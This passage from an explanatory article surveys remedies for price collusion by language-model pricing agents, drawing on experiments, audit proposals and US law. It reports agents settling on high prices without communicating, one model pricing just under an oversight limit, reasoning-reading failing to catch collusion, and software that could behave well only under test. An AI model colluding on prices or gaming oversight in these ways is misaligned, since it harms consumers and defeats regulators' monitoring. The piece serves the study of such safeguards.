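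Adding the third seller lowered prices the most, even though it did not try to undercut anyone. It chose prices at random around the old competitive price of 1.47. With this seller in the market, the competitive price for the two shops is 1.38, and they charged less than that. Some of the fall comes from having another competitor, and a regulator cannot easily create a new firm. But the result suggests that making entry easier could help where agents have settled on a high price.

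The evidence on instructions is therefore mixed. The warning lowered DeepSeek's prices, and Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini also responds to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, but the written ban in *Institutional AI* had no reliable effect across models. Instructions also depend on the firm's cooperation, and a shop that earns more when its agent keeps prices high has little reason to write an effective ban. Fish and colleagues found that small changes in wording can change prices a lot.

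### Reviewing prices in use

A regulator or platform could instead check each price as the agent sets it. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tried three versions of this with two sellers. One only logged the agents' prices, another asked the agent to revise a price once, and the third vetoed prices.

The best version depended on the model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level. Requests for a revision worked better for DeepSeek-Chat V3, whose prices fell below that level. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under all three versions and tended to be just under the limit.

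That last result points to a risk that a known price limit can give sellers a shared high price to settle on, which they have trouble finding when they cannot communicate. If a regulator that is unsure of costs sets the limit for the four kettle shops at 1.75, each shop may move to 1.74. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models and concluded that reading the agents' stated reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard against collusion either.

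### Auditing the results

An auditor can also judge pricing software by the prices it charged, without examining how it works. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that a seller passes if its swap regret is close to zero, meaning that it would have gained almost nothing by replacing the prices it charged with others.

The seller has to record its price, its sales and the probability with which it chose that price. The auditor can then use the seller's occasional random prices to estimate what it would have earned by charging differently. If a shop charges 1.60 in one round out of a hundred, the auditor gives those rounds a hundred times the weight to estimate the earnings from charging 1.60 in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* extends the test to sellers that never try some prices. Such a seller passes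 only if its regret would be low even under the worst-case assumption about those prices.

Hartline and colleagues prefer this to inspecting the software. The code of a large neural network reveals little about how it will behave. Tests in a simulated market can miss situations that arise in the real one, and a firm could design its software to behave well only during a test. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent.

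The audit's main weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. Suppose all four firms in the four-seller market charge 2.05. At the true cost of 1.00, any one of them could have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.35 by charging about 1.60, so it fails the audit. But if the product cost 1.74 to supply, 2.05 would be the best response to the other three firms' prices, so a firm passes if the auditor considers that cost possible. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning sellers, which failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely but passed when the range of possible costs extended far enough above the true cost. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

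The audit might also flag the wrong firm. In the example of one fast and one slow kettle shop, the slow shop charges 1.64 and the fast shop 1.55. The audit takes the rival's price as given, so the slow shop appears to have missed a profitable cut to about 1.50, which would have raised its profit from 0.24 to nearly 0.26. The fast shop has no regret, although its ability to respond raised both prices.

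Some language-model agents would be easier to audit than others. In Bichler and colleagues' summary set-up, the agent returns a probability for each price, which is close to the record the audit needs. Lee's agents named a single price and hardly changed it after 30 rounds, so it would be hard to prove that no other price was better, whether or not they were colluding. A firm could solve this by adding a little random variation to its agent's prices.

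### What the law can reach

Hartline and colleagues cite American court rulings from 1939 and 1946 that found illegal collusion without proof that the firms communicated. More recent decisions require either evidence of an agreement or parallel prices together with something that tends to rule out independent action.

One reason is that courts would struggle to write an order against such pricing. In a 1988 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote that it was undesirable but that it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". A court can order a shop owner to stop phoning competitors, but it cannot sensibly order the owner to set prices without thinking about how those competitors will react.

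Software may weaken this objection, because a firm can change what its software responds to and record every decision. Hartline and colleagues suggest that a failed audit could serve the purpose that evidence of communication serves now. This would change the law for individual sellers. They note that it is already illegal for a supplier or platform to coordinate sellers on an algorithm known to produce prices above the competitive level.

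Two recent state laws deal mainly with shared software. California's, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. The law prohibits using or distributing such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and prohibits pressuring another firm to adopt the prices the software recommends. It also makes cases easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rental housing. It restricts landlords' use of software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents.

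Neither law makes a high price illegal by itself. If four kettle shops each used their own agent to set prices from public price data, with no agreement and no shared software, neither law would apply to them. If all four used the same commercial language model, California's definition might cover the model, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or pressure.

### Which remedies carry over to language-model agents

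The direct evidence is strongest for penalties, which worked in two experiments with different language models and different kinds of market. In both experiments, the researchers knew the competitive outcome, which gave the monitoring program an advantage that a real regulator would lack. If every kettle shop's cost rises from 1.00 to 1.10, the competitive price rises from 1.33 to 1.43, and a penalty based on the old competitive price would fine all four shops for an increase that involves no collusion. Limits on individual prices have the same problem.

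The prominence rule avoids it, because the platform only has to compare posted prices. The rule is promising for language-model sellers, which could read it in their prompts instead of learning it over thousands of rounds. But Johnson and colleagues tested it only on Q-learning programs, and language models might respond less. Lee's Claude and Gemini agents rarely reacted when a rival undercut them, so they might also be slow to compete for a protected place. The rule would have less effect if customers' agents searched several marketplaces and ignored each one's ranking.

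Instructions and price reviews are easy to apply to language models, but their effects differ so much between models that results for one don't reliably predict results for another. A regulator would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever providers updated their models.

The experiments also leave out how firms would respond to a remedy. The researchers chose the models and prompts and kept them fixed after introducing one. A real firm that lost profit could reword its prompt, switch to a model that prices just under the limit, or report higher costs. A useful test would let firms make such changes over many rounds while the regulator had to estimate costs from the data. It would also need to let sellers spend money on advertising or faster software, since a remedy that lowers prices could still lead them to compete in more wasteful ways.
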